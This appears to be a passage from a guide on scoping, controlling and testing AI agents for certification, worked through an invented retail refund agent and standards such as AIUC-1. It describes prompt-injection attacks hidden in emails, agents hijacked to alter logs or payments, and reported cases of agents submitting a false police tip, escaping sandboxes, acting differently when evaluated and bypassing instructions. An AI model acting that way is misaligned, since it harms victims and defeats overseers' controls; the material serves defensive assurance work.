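A higher-tier agent is more independent but not always more dangerous. Hsu and colleagues think a well-designed T4 agent may be safer than a T3 agent whose human backup is unreliable. The retailer's agent is at T3 only while employees are available to take over. If they go home at ten and the agent keeps paying refunds, the T3 claim is false for the rest of the night.

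The difference between T2 and T3 depends on how people behave. A setting can require an employee to approve every refund, but it can't make the employee consider each one. If the log showed 5,000 approvals in a row, most of them within two seconds, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as T3 even if the setting required approval. They suggest measuring how long approvals take and how often employees edit or reject a proposal. An assessor can also insert harmless but incorrect proposals, block them before they take effect, and count how many the employees catch. Nobody has yet established which results should count as evidence of genuine review.

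Each part of the scope has to be capable of turning out false. The findings below apply their tests to the refund agent.

Example (invented):

| Part | Entry for the refund agent | Finding that would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| T | T3, with employees taking over unclear claims | Unclear claims wait for hours, or employees approve them without reading |
| O | Refund requests on US orders | The agent refunds a Canadian order when it should have stopped |
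| A⁺ | Read orders, email customers, refund the original card | The agent's credentials also allow payments to a new card |
| A⁻ | Issue vouchers, change its own limits | The agent manages to issue a voucher in a test |
| C | The payment system blocks refunds above $200 | The limit is in the policy but missing from the live settings |

The claim about permitted actions fails if the agent's credentials allow anything outside the list, even if the agent has done nothing wrong. This makes the list of permitted actions more important than the list of prohibited ones, since nobody can think of everything an agent shouldn't do.

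*Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) reports an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Its instructions told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. On a page about an unsolved killing, it found a police tip form and submitted a false report of having seen someone near the scene. The police system flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. No instruction had ruled out submitting a form. Anyone writing a list of permitted actions would have had to decide beforehand whether the agent could submit forms at all.

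It is still worth listing the prohibited actions, so that the assessor knows what to try and the reader knows what to rule out. In one example from Hsu and colleagues, an agent reviews alerts about possible financial crime in retail banking. It may read case data, draft a narrative and recommend a decision, but it may not close a case, freeze an account or contact a customer. The scope statement also excludes whole subjects, such as terrorist financing and sanctions evasion. A bank that read only "reviews financial-crime alerts" could easily assume that the assessment covered them.

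The main gap in the scheme is the operating domain. Hsu and colleagues list 52 possible uses, all in financial services, and say experts in other fields would have to write their own. The retailer could reuse the tiers and the classes of action but would have to write its own description of its domain.

### Platforms that host thousands of agents

Some firms build agents on shared platforms so quickly that nobody could write a full scope statement for each one. At the payments company Stripe, one platform connects an agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools, and teams continuously create and change their own agents. A single statement for the whole platform would be too broad to rule anything out. Separate statements could all miss the same fault, such as a credential template that gives every agent too much access.

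Hsu and colleagues propose a Platform Baseline Profile, which sets a ceiling on what any agent on the platform can do. It makes three claims about every session:

- The agent does not exceed a stated autonomy tier unless it passes a stated gate.
- Software makes actions outside a stated set unavailable, so the firm does not have to rely on a policy against them.
- The agent cannot reach data outside its authorised context.

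The platform must also keep a permanent record of what each session could do, so that an assessor can later check the claims, which a single counterexample would disprove.

Each agent still has its own profile, which cites a particular version of the platform's profile and inherits its controls. If the retailer's platform blocked all payments above $500, the refund agent would inherit that block, but its $200 limit would need separate evidence. The platform's profile also covers only containment, so the agent could get every refund under $500 wrong without breaching it.

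If the platform's claim fails, every profile that depends on it is void, yet the claim is hard to test. An assessor who finds no counterexample in a few hundred sessions can't conclude that none exists. The claim therefore has to rest mainly on the platform's design. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial testing of such agents at scale is an open problem.

### Agents that call other agents

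An agent that can call other agents may be able to do things its own tools don't allow.

Example (invented):

The refund agent can't pay a customer more than $200, but it can ask the retailer's marketing agent to send the customer a $500 voucher.

A statement that listed only the refund agent's tools would omit this. Hsu and colleagues propose recording how the agents are connected, who may delegate what, how credentials pass between them, and what each may do on another's behalf. The assessor would then test the whole system, because agents can together complete an action that none could perform alone.

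The retailer's simplest option is to prohibit delegation. If the agent needs to ask a delivery company's agent whether a parcel arrived, the scope statement should name that agent and limit the exchange to that question. The retailer can't control the answers, so the assessor should either test what happens when they are wrong or explicitly exclude such errors from the rating's scope. Zhao leaves who is responsible along a chain of agents to future work.

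### Models hosted by another firm

The retailer's agent sends requests to a model that an outside provider runs. The provider could update the model or its safety settings even if the retailer changes nothing.

One option is to divide the controls among the companies involved. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) apply to companies that develop, train and distribute models. The Alliance has separate guidelines for application providers, which build products on those models, and for AI customers, which use the products and are responsible for controls in their own organisations. The retailer would be an AI customer if it bought a finished agent and an application provider if it built one.

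The scope statement should name the model version and its host, and list what the assessor accepted without examining it. To check that the deployed agent is the documented one, Zhao would compare the identifiers in the agent's run records with the versions that should be in use. This would detect a switch to a new version, but not a change to the model if the provider kept the old identifier.

### The refund agent's scope statement

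The retailer's marketing department might prefer something like this:

*The retailer's AI agent handles refunds safely and accurately, within approved limits and with human oversight.*

The table compares this wording with a full statement. The retailer's own tests used only honest customers, but this assessment also covers some dishonest ones.

Example (invented):

| Part | Vague version | Full version | What the vague version lets through |
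|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | "The retailer's AI agent" | The refund agent on the live US website, as identified on 1 October 2026 | The retailer could use the certificate for any of its agents |
| Autonomy | "With human oversight" | T3. Employees take over unclear claims, and the agent pays nothing when no employee is on duty | One employee could read a summary once a month |
| Domain | Not stated | Requests in English about US orders, including from customers who lie about deliveries or hide instructions in emails | The agent could handle foreign orders that nobody tested |
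| Permitted actions | "Handles refunds" | Read orders, email the customer, and refund the original card up to a total of $200 per order | The agent could pay five refunds of $200 on one order |
| Prohibited actions | Not stated | Everything else, including payments to a new card, vouchers, changes to its own limits and requests to other agents | A thief could have a refund sent to a different card |
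| Controls | "Within approved limits" | The payment system enforces the limit, and an employee can stop the agent | The limit could exist only in the agent's instructions |
| Criteria and decision rule | "Safely and accurately" | Refund policy, version 6. No payment outside the limits, and at least 99.5% of sampled decisions correct | The assessor could pass an agent that gets one refund in ten wrong |
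| Records and writers | Not stated | Payment log (payment processor), order records (order system), live settings (IT team), activity log (the agent) | The assessor could rely entirely on the agent's own log |
| Period | Not stated | 1–31 October 2026 | The retailer could pick its best week |
| Exclusions | None | Organised fraud across many accounts, stolen employee credentials, the model provider's security, advice on subjects other than refunds | Readers could assume that the assessment covered all of these |

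The full version is more useful, even where it makes the agent look worse. At 99.5% accuracy, the agent could make 200 mistakes in 40,000 tasks. If each were a wrong refund at the limit, they would cost $40,000 a month. An insurer can work this out and decide whether to ask for a stricter rule. It can also see that the certificate does not cover organised fraud, and ask for a separate test before it sells the policy.

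### How AIUC-1 sets its scope

In its July 2026 response, AIUC says it scopes an AIUC-1 assessment by the agent's capabilities, architecture and deployment context.

The same document shows how this could work for a refund agent. The evidence would include the settings that authorise each tool, the transaction limits and the records of tool calls. An independent tester would then attempt unauthorised actions, try to reach restricted data and try to make the agent act outside its intended scope. Human approval of sensitive actions is a supplemental control, so a buyer shouldn't assume that a certified refund agent has it.

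Some whole requirements are optional too, including those for flagging high-risk outputs for human review and letting users step in while the agent is working. Two certified agents may therefore have met somewhat different requirements, and a buyer needs to know which ones applied.

AIUC also recommended that financial firms record the configuration in scope, the approved limits on its operation, the version of the criteria, and the date and scope of testing. A buyer could reasonably ask any certified vendor for the same information.

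### How companies game the scope

Narrowing the scope is often cheaper than fixing the agent. A company with a dozen agents could submit one that answers questions about opening hours and leave out the one that pays refunds. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one. AIUC has since proposed a definition, but for the Financial Stability Board's glossary. Schellman says that companies with several agents typically start with those that have the most autonomy, the most sensitive data or the worst potential consequences. That is good practice, but a company that wants an easy certificate has an incentive to do the opposite.

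A company can also submit the right agent without its riskiest tools. The retailer could turn off refunds for the assessment and turn them back on afterwards. A less obvious method is to leave a risk out of the list that AIUC-1 requires a company to define for its agent. Some of the outside tests follow that list, so they might not cover refund fraud if the retailer left it out. The separate tests of tool calls could still find part of the problem.

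The most visible abuse is advertising a whole product line or company on the strength of one certificate. Companies often do this through loose wording, not necessarily on purpose. Fieldguide (2026), which sells software to audit firms, announced that its "Field Agents" had achieved AIUC-1 certification. In the same press release, Fieldguide called itself the first AI platform in its category to meet the standard, and quoted AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani as saying that auditors can now "confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy". Nobody can audit that kind of claim, and AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board two months later that assurance does not guarantee safety.

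Other announcements also leave buyers unable to tell which agent an assessor examined. Intercom, a customer-service software company, announced that "Intercom is now AIUC-1 certified", although the standard applies to agents. BlackLine says it is the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*), but a platform could contain one agent or dozens. BSI markets the certification as a way for organisations to show that "their AI agents" are safe, secure and reliable enough for real use.

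A certificate for a company's management system can cause similar confusion. Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope* includes a sample scope statement that covers the management system for a company's role as a provider of AI services and products. A salesperson could truthfully describe that company as certified for AI, but the certificate would not show that a particular agent works.

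*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that even a rigorous evaluation may offer little insight if people report it selectively or obscurely, and proposes a standard card that discloses the evaluation's context. For agents, the card should show what the applicant left out as well as what it submitted. A line such as "Covers 1 of the retailer's 12 agents, with the voucher tool disabled" would discourage most selective reporting of this kind.

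A scheme owner can go further and take the choice away from the applicant. The Government of Canada's *Level 1 cyber certification scoping guide* requires a supplier to identify all the assets and activities that handle protected government information. A scheme for agents could similarly require a company to include every agent that can move customers' money. This would make certification more expensive, and some companies would not apply, but the retailer could no longer earn the certificate by submitting only its opening-hours agent. Until schemes adopt such a rule, buyers should ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the assessor examined, and compare them with what they are about to use.

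## Choosing the controls the level rests on

The scope statement lists what the agent may do. The assessor can use that list to work out what could go wrong and check whether the retailer has controls that would prevent or limit it. An assessor who works from a generic checklist might spend days testing for offensive language and never notice that any employee can raise the refund limit.

### Starting from the harms

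For each permission, the assessor asks what is the worst the agent could do with it, by mistake or because someone manipulated the agent. The assessor then looks for controls that would prevent, limit, detect or reverse that harm.

Example (invented):

| Harm | Prevent | Limit | Detect | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays a thief | The payment system accepts only the original card | $200 per order | An alert when the agent tries another card | The retailer asks the bank to return the money |
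| The agent refunds a parcel that arrived | The agent checks the delivery record | $200 per order and a daily total | An employee checks a sample of refunds | The retailer asks the customer to repay |
| The agent emails one customer's details to another | The email tool sends only to the address on the order | The agent can open only one order at a time | A daily comparison of recipients with orders | Impossible |

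Where one control is weak, the others need to be stronger. Nobody can take back an email once it is sent, so the retailer needs very good prevention. Delivery records are sometimes wrong, so some bad refunds will get through and the retailer has to rely on the limits.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the cyber agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, similarly advises organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, then choose safeguards to match. It also refers readers to published lists of threats, including the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which covers risks such as tool misuse and the abuse of an agent's privileges. An assessor can use these lists to find harms they overlooked, but the agencies warn that lists written for language models can omit attacks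 that work only on agents.

The assessor can put a rough figure on some harms. AIUC suggested that financial firms track the maximum value and speed of an agent's transactions, and how long it takes to detect and contain an error. Multiplying the three gives the most that the agent could pay out before someone stops it:

maximum loss = largest refund × refunds per minute × minutes until someone stops the agent

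Example (invented):

| Largest refund | Refunds per minute | Time until someone stops the agent | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 10 | 3 hours | $360,000 |
| $200 | 10 | 15 minutes | $30,000 |
| $200 | 1 | 3 hours | $36,000 |

The $200 limit does little by itself if the agent can pay thousands of refunds before anyone notices. A faster stop or a lower rate cuts the loss by about 90%. The retailer could also have the payment system block all refunds once the day's total reached $25,000, which would cap the daily loss however slowly staff reacted. If it set the cap too low, honest customers would have to wait for refunds during busy periods.

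### Software limits, written policies and refusals

The retailer could try to stop a $500 refund by having the payment system reject it, forbidding it in a written policy, or relying on the model to refuse to attempt it. An assessor should not give these controls equal weight.

| Kind of control | Refund example | How it fails | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit enforced in software | The payment system rejects refunds above $200 | Someone changes the setting, or the agent finds a way around it | The live setting, and attempts that fail |
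| Written policy | "Only the head of support may raise the limit" | People ignore it or don't know about it | Records showing that people follow it |
| The model's own refusal | The agent declines to refund $500 | Someone words the request differently | Results from many varied attempts |

A software limit outside the model deserves the most weight because it blocks the payment whatever the model does. A refusal is less dependable because the same model may refuse a request many times and then comply with a reworded version. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation and may bypass their instructions to achieve a goal. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (August 2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had seen some agents take part in harmful activity during tests, including attempts to insert malicious code into an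 open code project.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly told organisations in its August guidance not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework, because these may not be enough for riskier uses.

A policy can't stop an agent that is technically able to break it. In one scenario from the Australian guidance, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security updates. A malicious insider asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, even though the insider has no authority over them.

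If an instruction such as "never refund more than $200" exists only in the agent's prompt, it works only when the model follows it, even if the company calls it a limit. The assessor should treat it as a refusal by the model and ask where the software would block a larger refund if the model ignored the instruction.

Policies are still necessary for decisions that software can't make, such as who may raise the limit. The assessor should give the retailer credit for a policy only if records show that employees follow it.

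### Identity, permissions and limits

An agent should have its own account. If it shares an employee's login, nobody can tell from the records which of them made a payment, and the agent inherits every permission the employee has. The agencies recommend giving each agent a separate identity with its own cryptographic keys and keeping a register of approved agents. The systems agents use should refuse any agent or key that isn't on the register.

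The account should have only the permissions the agent needs, a principle security specialists call least privilege. The Australian guidance describes a procurement agent with broad access to email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted account took every action. With narrower permissions, the attacker could do much less.

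Permissions also have to stay correct while the agent is running. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer-support agent checks its permissions at startup and keeps relying on the result. An attacker who has compromised a scheduling component can use the agent to reach account-management functions and, from there, the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend checking authorisation for every request, which is consistent with the Zero Trust Architecture guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. Under that guidance, systems don't trust a user just because the user is already inside the network.

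To test these controls, the assessor can:

- compare the account's live permissions with the scope statement
- use the agent's credentials to attempt something outside the scope, such as issuing a voucher
- withdraw a permission during a session and check that the next request fails
- look for active agents and keys that are missing from the register

Tools, spending and network access need limits too. The retailer can give the agent a fixed list of tools and block all others. It can also deny all network connections except those to the services the agent needs, as the NCSC recommends. The assessor should try to exceed each limit in more than one way. For example, the retailer hasn't enforced a $200 refund limit per order if the payment system blocks a single $250 refund but allows two $150 refunds on the same order.

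### Human approval

*NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) describes the NCSC's three degrees of human involvement. A person is "in the loop" when they act on the agent's suggestions, "on the loop" when they approve each step the agent takes, and "out of the loop" when they let it act alone. The Australian guidance uses "human in the loop" for approval as well, so a certificate should describe what the person does rather than rely on the label.

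The agencies say that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. They recommend requiring approval for actions that have a high impact or where an error would have serious consequences, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

Requiring approval for everything is expensive and may not work well.

Example (invented):

The agent pays 10,000 refunds a month. If an employee spent two minutes reviewing each one, the reviews would take about 333 hours, or about two full-time jobs. Reviewing only the 500 unclear claims would take about 17 hours.

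If the retailer assigned one person to review every refund, that person would have less than a minute for each and might soon approve them without reading. Reviewing only the unclear claims is more realistic, but the retailer then depends on the agent to identify them. It can reduce this dependence with fixed rules, such as sending every third claim from the same customer to an employee.

Evidence on how well people review agents' work is limited. *Vibe Coding Weekly #42* summarised a study of 25,264 code changes written by agents. In 79% of cases, the developer who had prompted the agent reviewed and modified its work, but only one workflow in eight involved a second person. A developer who gave the agent the wrong instructions may not notice that the result is wrong. The figures also don't measure how many errors the reviewers missed.

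An assessor shouldn't assume that review works as well in a support department as it does among programmers. Hsu and colleagues propose measuring how much time employees spend on each claim and what share of planted errors they catch. These measurements would be better evidence than a policy that says employees review claims.

### Instructions hidden in content

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in content that the agent reads. A customer could write "the manager has approved a second refund" in white text at the bottom of an email, where the agent would read it but an employee wouldn't see it. The agent receives both its own instructions and the email as text, so it can mistake part of the email for instructions. Hidden instructions can also arrive through a website or a tool's response.

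The agencies recommend that developers give the agent a clear order of priority for instructions, filter suspicious messages, and have a second agent check new tasks against policy before the first one carries them out. They say that controls on inputs can "partially mitigate" such risks, but give no success rates. They warn that the results of security evaluations may depend on small changes in wording, so a filter that blocks one version of an attack could miss another.

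Even a good filter gives limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If a filter blocks each attempt independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is 1 − *pⁿ*.

| Share of attempts blocked | Chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through |
|---|---|
| 95% | 99.4% |
| 99% | 63.4% |
| 99.9% | 9.5% |

Real attempts aren't independent, so an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than this, and one who repeats the same trick will do worse. But customers can send the refund agent as many emails as they like, so the retailer should assume some attacks will succeed. If the payment system sends money only to the original card and blocks a second refund above the limit, a successful attack gains the customer at most $200 per order. The filter is still useful because it reduces the number of these losses.

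### Isolation

Isolation limits what an agent can reach if it misbehaves. The agent usually runs in a sandbox, a closed environment with access to only a few outside resources. According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, the NCSC advises organisations to always use a robust sandbox and, where possible, to separate the agent from its supporting systems and from the servers that run the model.

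Sandboxes failed repeatedly in 2026. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that several frontier agents escaped from test environments and broke into other companies' networks. OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Anthropic disclosed two incidents, and Meta and Google disclosed one each.

The refund agent is a less demanding case because it can't run code, so it has far fewer ways to attack its sandbox than an agent with programming tools. But the NCSC warns that agents can discover weak settings and vulnerabilities in their technical controls, so an assessor shouldn't accept a diagram of the sandbox as proof that it works. The assessor can test whether attempts to connect from inside the sandbox to an unapproved website, the retailer's other databases and the system that stores the logs all fail,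 as they should.

### Logs, monitoring and the stop

A log is weak evidence if the agent can edit it. The agencies recommend running agents where they have no write access to logs. The refund agent's activity log should therefore go to a separate system, and the assessor should compare it with the payment processor's records. A payment missing from the log shows that the log is incomplete, while a logged refund with no matching payment shows that the agent recorded a refund that didn't happen.

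Some companies also keep the model's written reasoning. AIUC advises against treating it as authoritative, because it may differ from the steps the model took. The retailer should record what the agent read, which tools it called and with what settings, who approved each action, and what happened. An assessor can check these records against other systems, which isn't possible with the model's written reasoning.

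Logs help only if someone looks at them. The agencies recommend software that compares the agent's behaviour with its normal pattern and raises an alert or pauses the agent when that behaviour changes. The assessor can test this by triggering an alert with harmless test transactions and measuring how long an employee takes to respond.

That employee must then be able to stop the agent. The NCSC advises organisations to make sure they can halt it immediately, if necessary by cutting its network access and its connection to the model. In Professional Security's report, Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx adds that someone must be able to do this "without a meeting".

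A written procedure is not enough evidence that an agent can be stopped, so the assessor should ask for an unannounced drill. The assessor should check the payments as well as the chat window, because closing the window won't stop 300 refunds the agent has already queued.

### Recovery, suppliers and changes

After an incident, the retailer needs to restore a safe version of the agent, and the agencies recommend keeping earlier versions for this purpose. Restoring the software doesn't recover lost money, so the retailer also needs a way to find every affected order, correct the records, contact customers and compensate the brands that lost money. The assessor can choose a past mistake and ask the staff to show what they did about it. If there hasn't been one, a rehearsal is the next best evidence.

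AIUC proposes recording near misses too, with details such as the source of the failure, the time to detection and the control that prevented a loss. This would help the retailer notice that it relies on one control more than it realised. If the payment system blocked 50 attempts by the agent last month to issue refunds over $200, nobody lost money, but the agent is clearly not following its instructions.

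Suppliers can introduce risks that the retailer never sees. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe attackers publishing malicious tools under names similar to those of legitimate tools, and warn that agents may choose a tool because its description is persuasive. They recommend a list of approved tools and versions, regular checks on each, and plain, standardised descriptions.

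The retailer should also control its own changes. To check this, the assessor should sample changes from the system's own history and look for an approval for each one. A sample from the retailer's list of approved changes would miss any change made without approval.

### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 covers most of these controls, although it doesn't require all of them. It has six domains:

| Domain | Examples of what it covers | How it could apply to the refund agent (invented) |
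|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Access to data, separation of customers, secrets | One customer can't obtain another's order history |
| Security | Adversarial testing, filters on inputs | Testers try to manipulate the agent by email |
| Safety | A list of risks, tests before launch, tests for harmful or out-of-scope outputs | The retailer lists refund fraud as a risk |
| Reliability | False statements, tool permissions, transaction limits | The payment system enforces the $200 limit |
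| Accountability | Failure plans, change approvals, supplier checks, logs | A manager approves a new model version |
| Society | Misuse for cyberattacks or catastrophic harm | Little relevance, because the agent has only three tools |

The January 2026 version of AIUC-1 contained 49 requirements, according to LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*. Aguardic, a compliance vendor, also counts 49. AIUC issued another release on 15 July, and the numbers have probably changed. Aguardic lists seven requirements for data and privacy, but AIUC's July submission to the Financial Stability Board refers to an eighth, on secrets. Buyers comparing certificates should therefore check which version each one names.

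The number of requirements a company meets does not measure how safe its agent is. Aguardic points out that a company can meet some requirements with automated technical controls and others only with documents and processes. A company that meets 49 requirements may still have a weak control over the one harm a buyer cares about.

AIUC revises the standard every quarter. According to Tevora, a consultancy, recent revisions have added requirements on agents' identities and access, and on the security of two protocols. These are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects them to each other. The additions matter for the refund agent if it looks up parcels through a delivery company's server, since that server could send it false information or hidden instructions.

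Testing of tool calls is mandatory, and outside experts must repeat the tests at least every three months (myctrl.tools reproduces the requirement in *Third-party testing of tool calls*). This frequency is one of the standard's strengths, because an annual test could miss a tool that the retailer added in February.

AIUC-1 makes monitoring of AI risks and human review of high-risk outputs optional, but the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call rigorous monitoring and human oversight "essential prerequisites". An agent could therefore earn an AIUC-1 certificate and still fall short of the agencies' advice. The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They don't set a financial threshold, so the retailer can argue that a $200 refund qualifies, but a $2,000 refund would be harder to defend.

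### ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2

Many suppliers will offer a buyer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a SOC 2 report instead of an assessment of the individual agent. Both can be useful, but neither covers the same thing as that assessment.

| | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | An agent | A company's system for managing AI | A service company's controls |
| What the assessor asks | Does the agent meet these requirements? | Does the company manage its AI risks as the standard requires? | Do the company's controls meet the chosen criteria? |
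| What it could show about the refund limit | Whether the limit exists and withstands tests | Whether the company assessed the risk of wrong refunds and gave someone responsibility for it | Whether only authorised staff can change the limit |
| What it could miss | Weaknesses outside the tests and the selected requirements | Faults in a particular agent | Bad decisions by an agent that uses its access correctly |

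Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company sets policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and audits itself. This makes the retailer more likely to notice a missing limit. But a company can follow a good process and still accept a risk that its insurer would reject.

SOC 2 reports use criteria in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is always included, and the company chooses whether to add the others. Processing integrity is the most relevant to whether refunds are correct, so a report without it may contain little about the agent's mistakes. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls at one date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period. Type 2 is much more useful to a buyer, because a refund limit in place on 1 October might have been off for most of September.

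The retailer's assessor can reuse parts of this evidence. If a recent Type 2 report shows that the retailer controls employee access and software changes well, and the agent runs on the same systems, the assessor can spend more time on the agent itself. The assessor would still need to test the agent's tools, refund decisions and resistance to hidden instructions.

### The refund agent's controls

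A floor is a minimum result on one control. If the result is lower, the assessor issues no level, however good the other results are. The retailer's scheme should set a floor on a control if nothing else would contain a serious harm when that control failed, or if the assessor couldn't trust the other results without it. If every control had a floor, a late staff training session could block a certificate as easily as a missing refund limit.

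Example (invented):

| Control | Main enforcement | Evidence that it works | Floor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds go only to the original card | Payment system | Attempts to pay other cards fail | Yes. One failure could let a thief collect the money |
| Refunds total at most $200 per order | Payment system | Single and repeated refunds above the total fail | Yes. The loss estimates depend on it |
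| Emails go only to the address on the order | Email tool | Messages to other addresses fail | Yes. Nobody can take back a customer's private details |
| The agent has its own account with minimum permissions | Access system | Live permissions match the scope, and other actions fail | Yes. Extra permissions could let the agent avoid the limits |
| The agent can't edit the payment log | Payment processor | Attempts to edit fail, and samples match the activity log | Yes. The assessor needs the log to check other results |
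| An employee can stop all payments within 15 minutes | Staff and payment system | An unannounced drill stops new and queued refunds | Yes. Errors could otherwise continue for hours |
| Two people must approve a higher limit | Settings system | One person's attempt fails | Yes. One person could otherwise remove the main protection |
| Refunds stop at $25,000 a day | Payment system | A test with a lower cap stops payments | No. The tested stop also limits the loss |
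| Employees decide unclear claims | Staff | Employees catch most planted errors | No. They will miss some, and the limits contain the cost |
| A filter blocks hidden instructions | Software and model | Varied attacks mostly fail | No. The payment limits have to hold when it fails |
| Staff can restore an earlier version and trace affected orders | Staff and software | A rehearsal succeeds | No. It repairs damage but doesn't prevent it |

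Most of the floors are software limits that an assessor can test directly. The insurer would pay for the losses if employees were slow to use the stop, so it might reasonably add the daily cap to the floors.

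## Testing the agent and judging the evidence

Once the scheme's controls and floors are set, the assessor has to find out whether the controls work and how often the agent makes mistakes. Documents, settings, payment records and tests can each provide only part of the evidence, and an agent with a perfect test score could still fail thousands of times a month.

### Five kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can show about the refund agent | What it can't show | Access the assessor needs |
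|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | What the retailer intends, such as a $200 limit | Whether anyone follows the policy | Copies of policies, procedures and earlier reports |
| Configuration | What the agent could do under the live settings | What the agent did | Read-only access to the settings and their change history |
| Records of real use | What the agent did in October | How it would handle a situation that never came up | Exports taken directly from the payment processor and other systems |
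| Ordinary task tests | How often it handles typical and difficult requests correctly | How it responds to someone trying to trick it | Test customers and orders, in the live system or a close copy |
| Adversarial tests | Whether the attacks that testers tried succeed | Whether a new attack would succeed | Permission to attack, the agent's instructions and tool list, and a way to block payments before money moves |

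The table lists kinds of evidence in order, from what the retailer intended to what happens under attack. The later kinds usually cost more, but they don't replace the earlier ones. Payment records, unlike 3,000 adversarial tests, can settle the retailer's claim that no order received more than $200 in October. But those records are little help if the insurer wants to know whether a customer could trick the agent next month, because perhaps nobody tried in October.

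Documents are the weakest evidence about behaviour, yet some certificates are based partly on them. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, a company can meet some requirements in AIUC-1's safety and society domains with documentation alone. Zeltser advises buyers to look for the specific tests behind those two domains.

Limited access restricts what an assessor can conclude. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. They want auditors to see confidential material under strict protections, such as having a few members of the audit team read sensitive documents on the company's premises under a nondisclosure agreement. The retailer could use the same arrangement for customers' emails. Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors define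 their own measures, since a company that chooses the measure can pick one it does well on.

### Planning the tests

Hsu and colleagues recommend a test plan that links each permitted and prohibited action to a specific operation by one of the agent's tools. The plan sets the number of runs and the minimum results before testing starts, and identifies likely failures each test could miss. It should also cover much more than routine work.

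Example (invented):

| Situation | Test | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Routine request | A customer reports a broken lamp and sends a photo | The agent pays the refund |
| Edge of the scope | A customer who has received $200 asks for $1 more on the same order | The payment system blocks the payment |
| Outside the scope | A customer asks about a Canadian order | The agent stops and tells an employee |
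| Tool failure | The delivery database doesn't respond | The agent waits or asks for help, and doesn't guess |
| Conflicting records | The courier reports a parcel both lost and delivered | The agent passes the claim to an employee |
| Slow handover | No employee answers for an hour | The agent pays nothing |
| Hostile input | An email contains hidden instructions | The agent ignores them |

The assessor should run each test more than once, because a language model can respond differently to the same request. If the agent handles the broken lamp correctly nine times out of ten, one run has a 10% chance of revealing the failure, five runs have a 41% chance, and 30 runs have a 96% chance. Princeton HAL, a university project that evaluates agents, recommends repeating runs and varying the conditions, for example by renaming data fields or deliberately introducing faults.

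To decide whether the agent passes, the assessor has to examine which tools it used and which rules it followed, as well as whether the customer got the money. If the agent pays the correct refund without checking the photo, it will also pay the next customer, whose lamp isn't broken.

Tests can also be wrong. One widely used test of customer-service agents originally contained 50 airline tasks. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of them because the others had faulty answers or descriptions. Some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy didn't allow it to cancel, so an agent could pass those tasks only by breaking the policy.

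Faults in the marking can be harder to spot. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) tested their own marking system on deliberately corrupted records of test runs. It accepted none of the 26 records in one set as clean. In another set, prepared externally, it caught 25 of 39, while simple log checks caught four. An assessor should therefore plant some known failures among the results and re-examine a sample of passes by hand.

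This matters for AIUC-1 because AI does much of the testing. According to TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*, an agent faces about 5,000 tests, which AI runs and analyses before people make the final check. Automation makes that many tests practical. But if people reviewed only the failures the AI flagged, they would not see the ones it missed.

Two competent testers can reach different results even if neither makes an outright error. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) took part in a joint exercise with other countries on how to test agents. The exercise studied methods because earlier exercises had shown that small changes in method could greatly change the outcome. The assessor should therefore record the software versions, data and settings so that someone else can repeat the tests.

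### What zero failures can show

If the refund agent passes all 3,000 of its tests, its failure rate could still be above zero, because an agent that rarely fails will often pass them all.

If the agent fails at rate *p* and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

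(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the agent has no failures in 3,000 tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The agent handles 40,000 tasks a month, so this result is still consistent with up to about 40 failures a month.

| Independent tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Average monthly failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 400 |
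| 3,000 | 0.1% | 40 |
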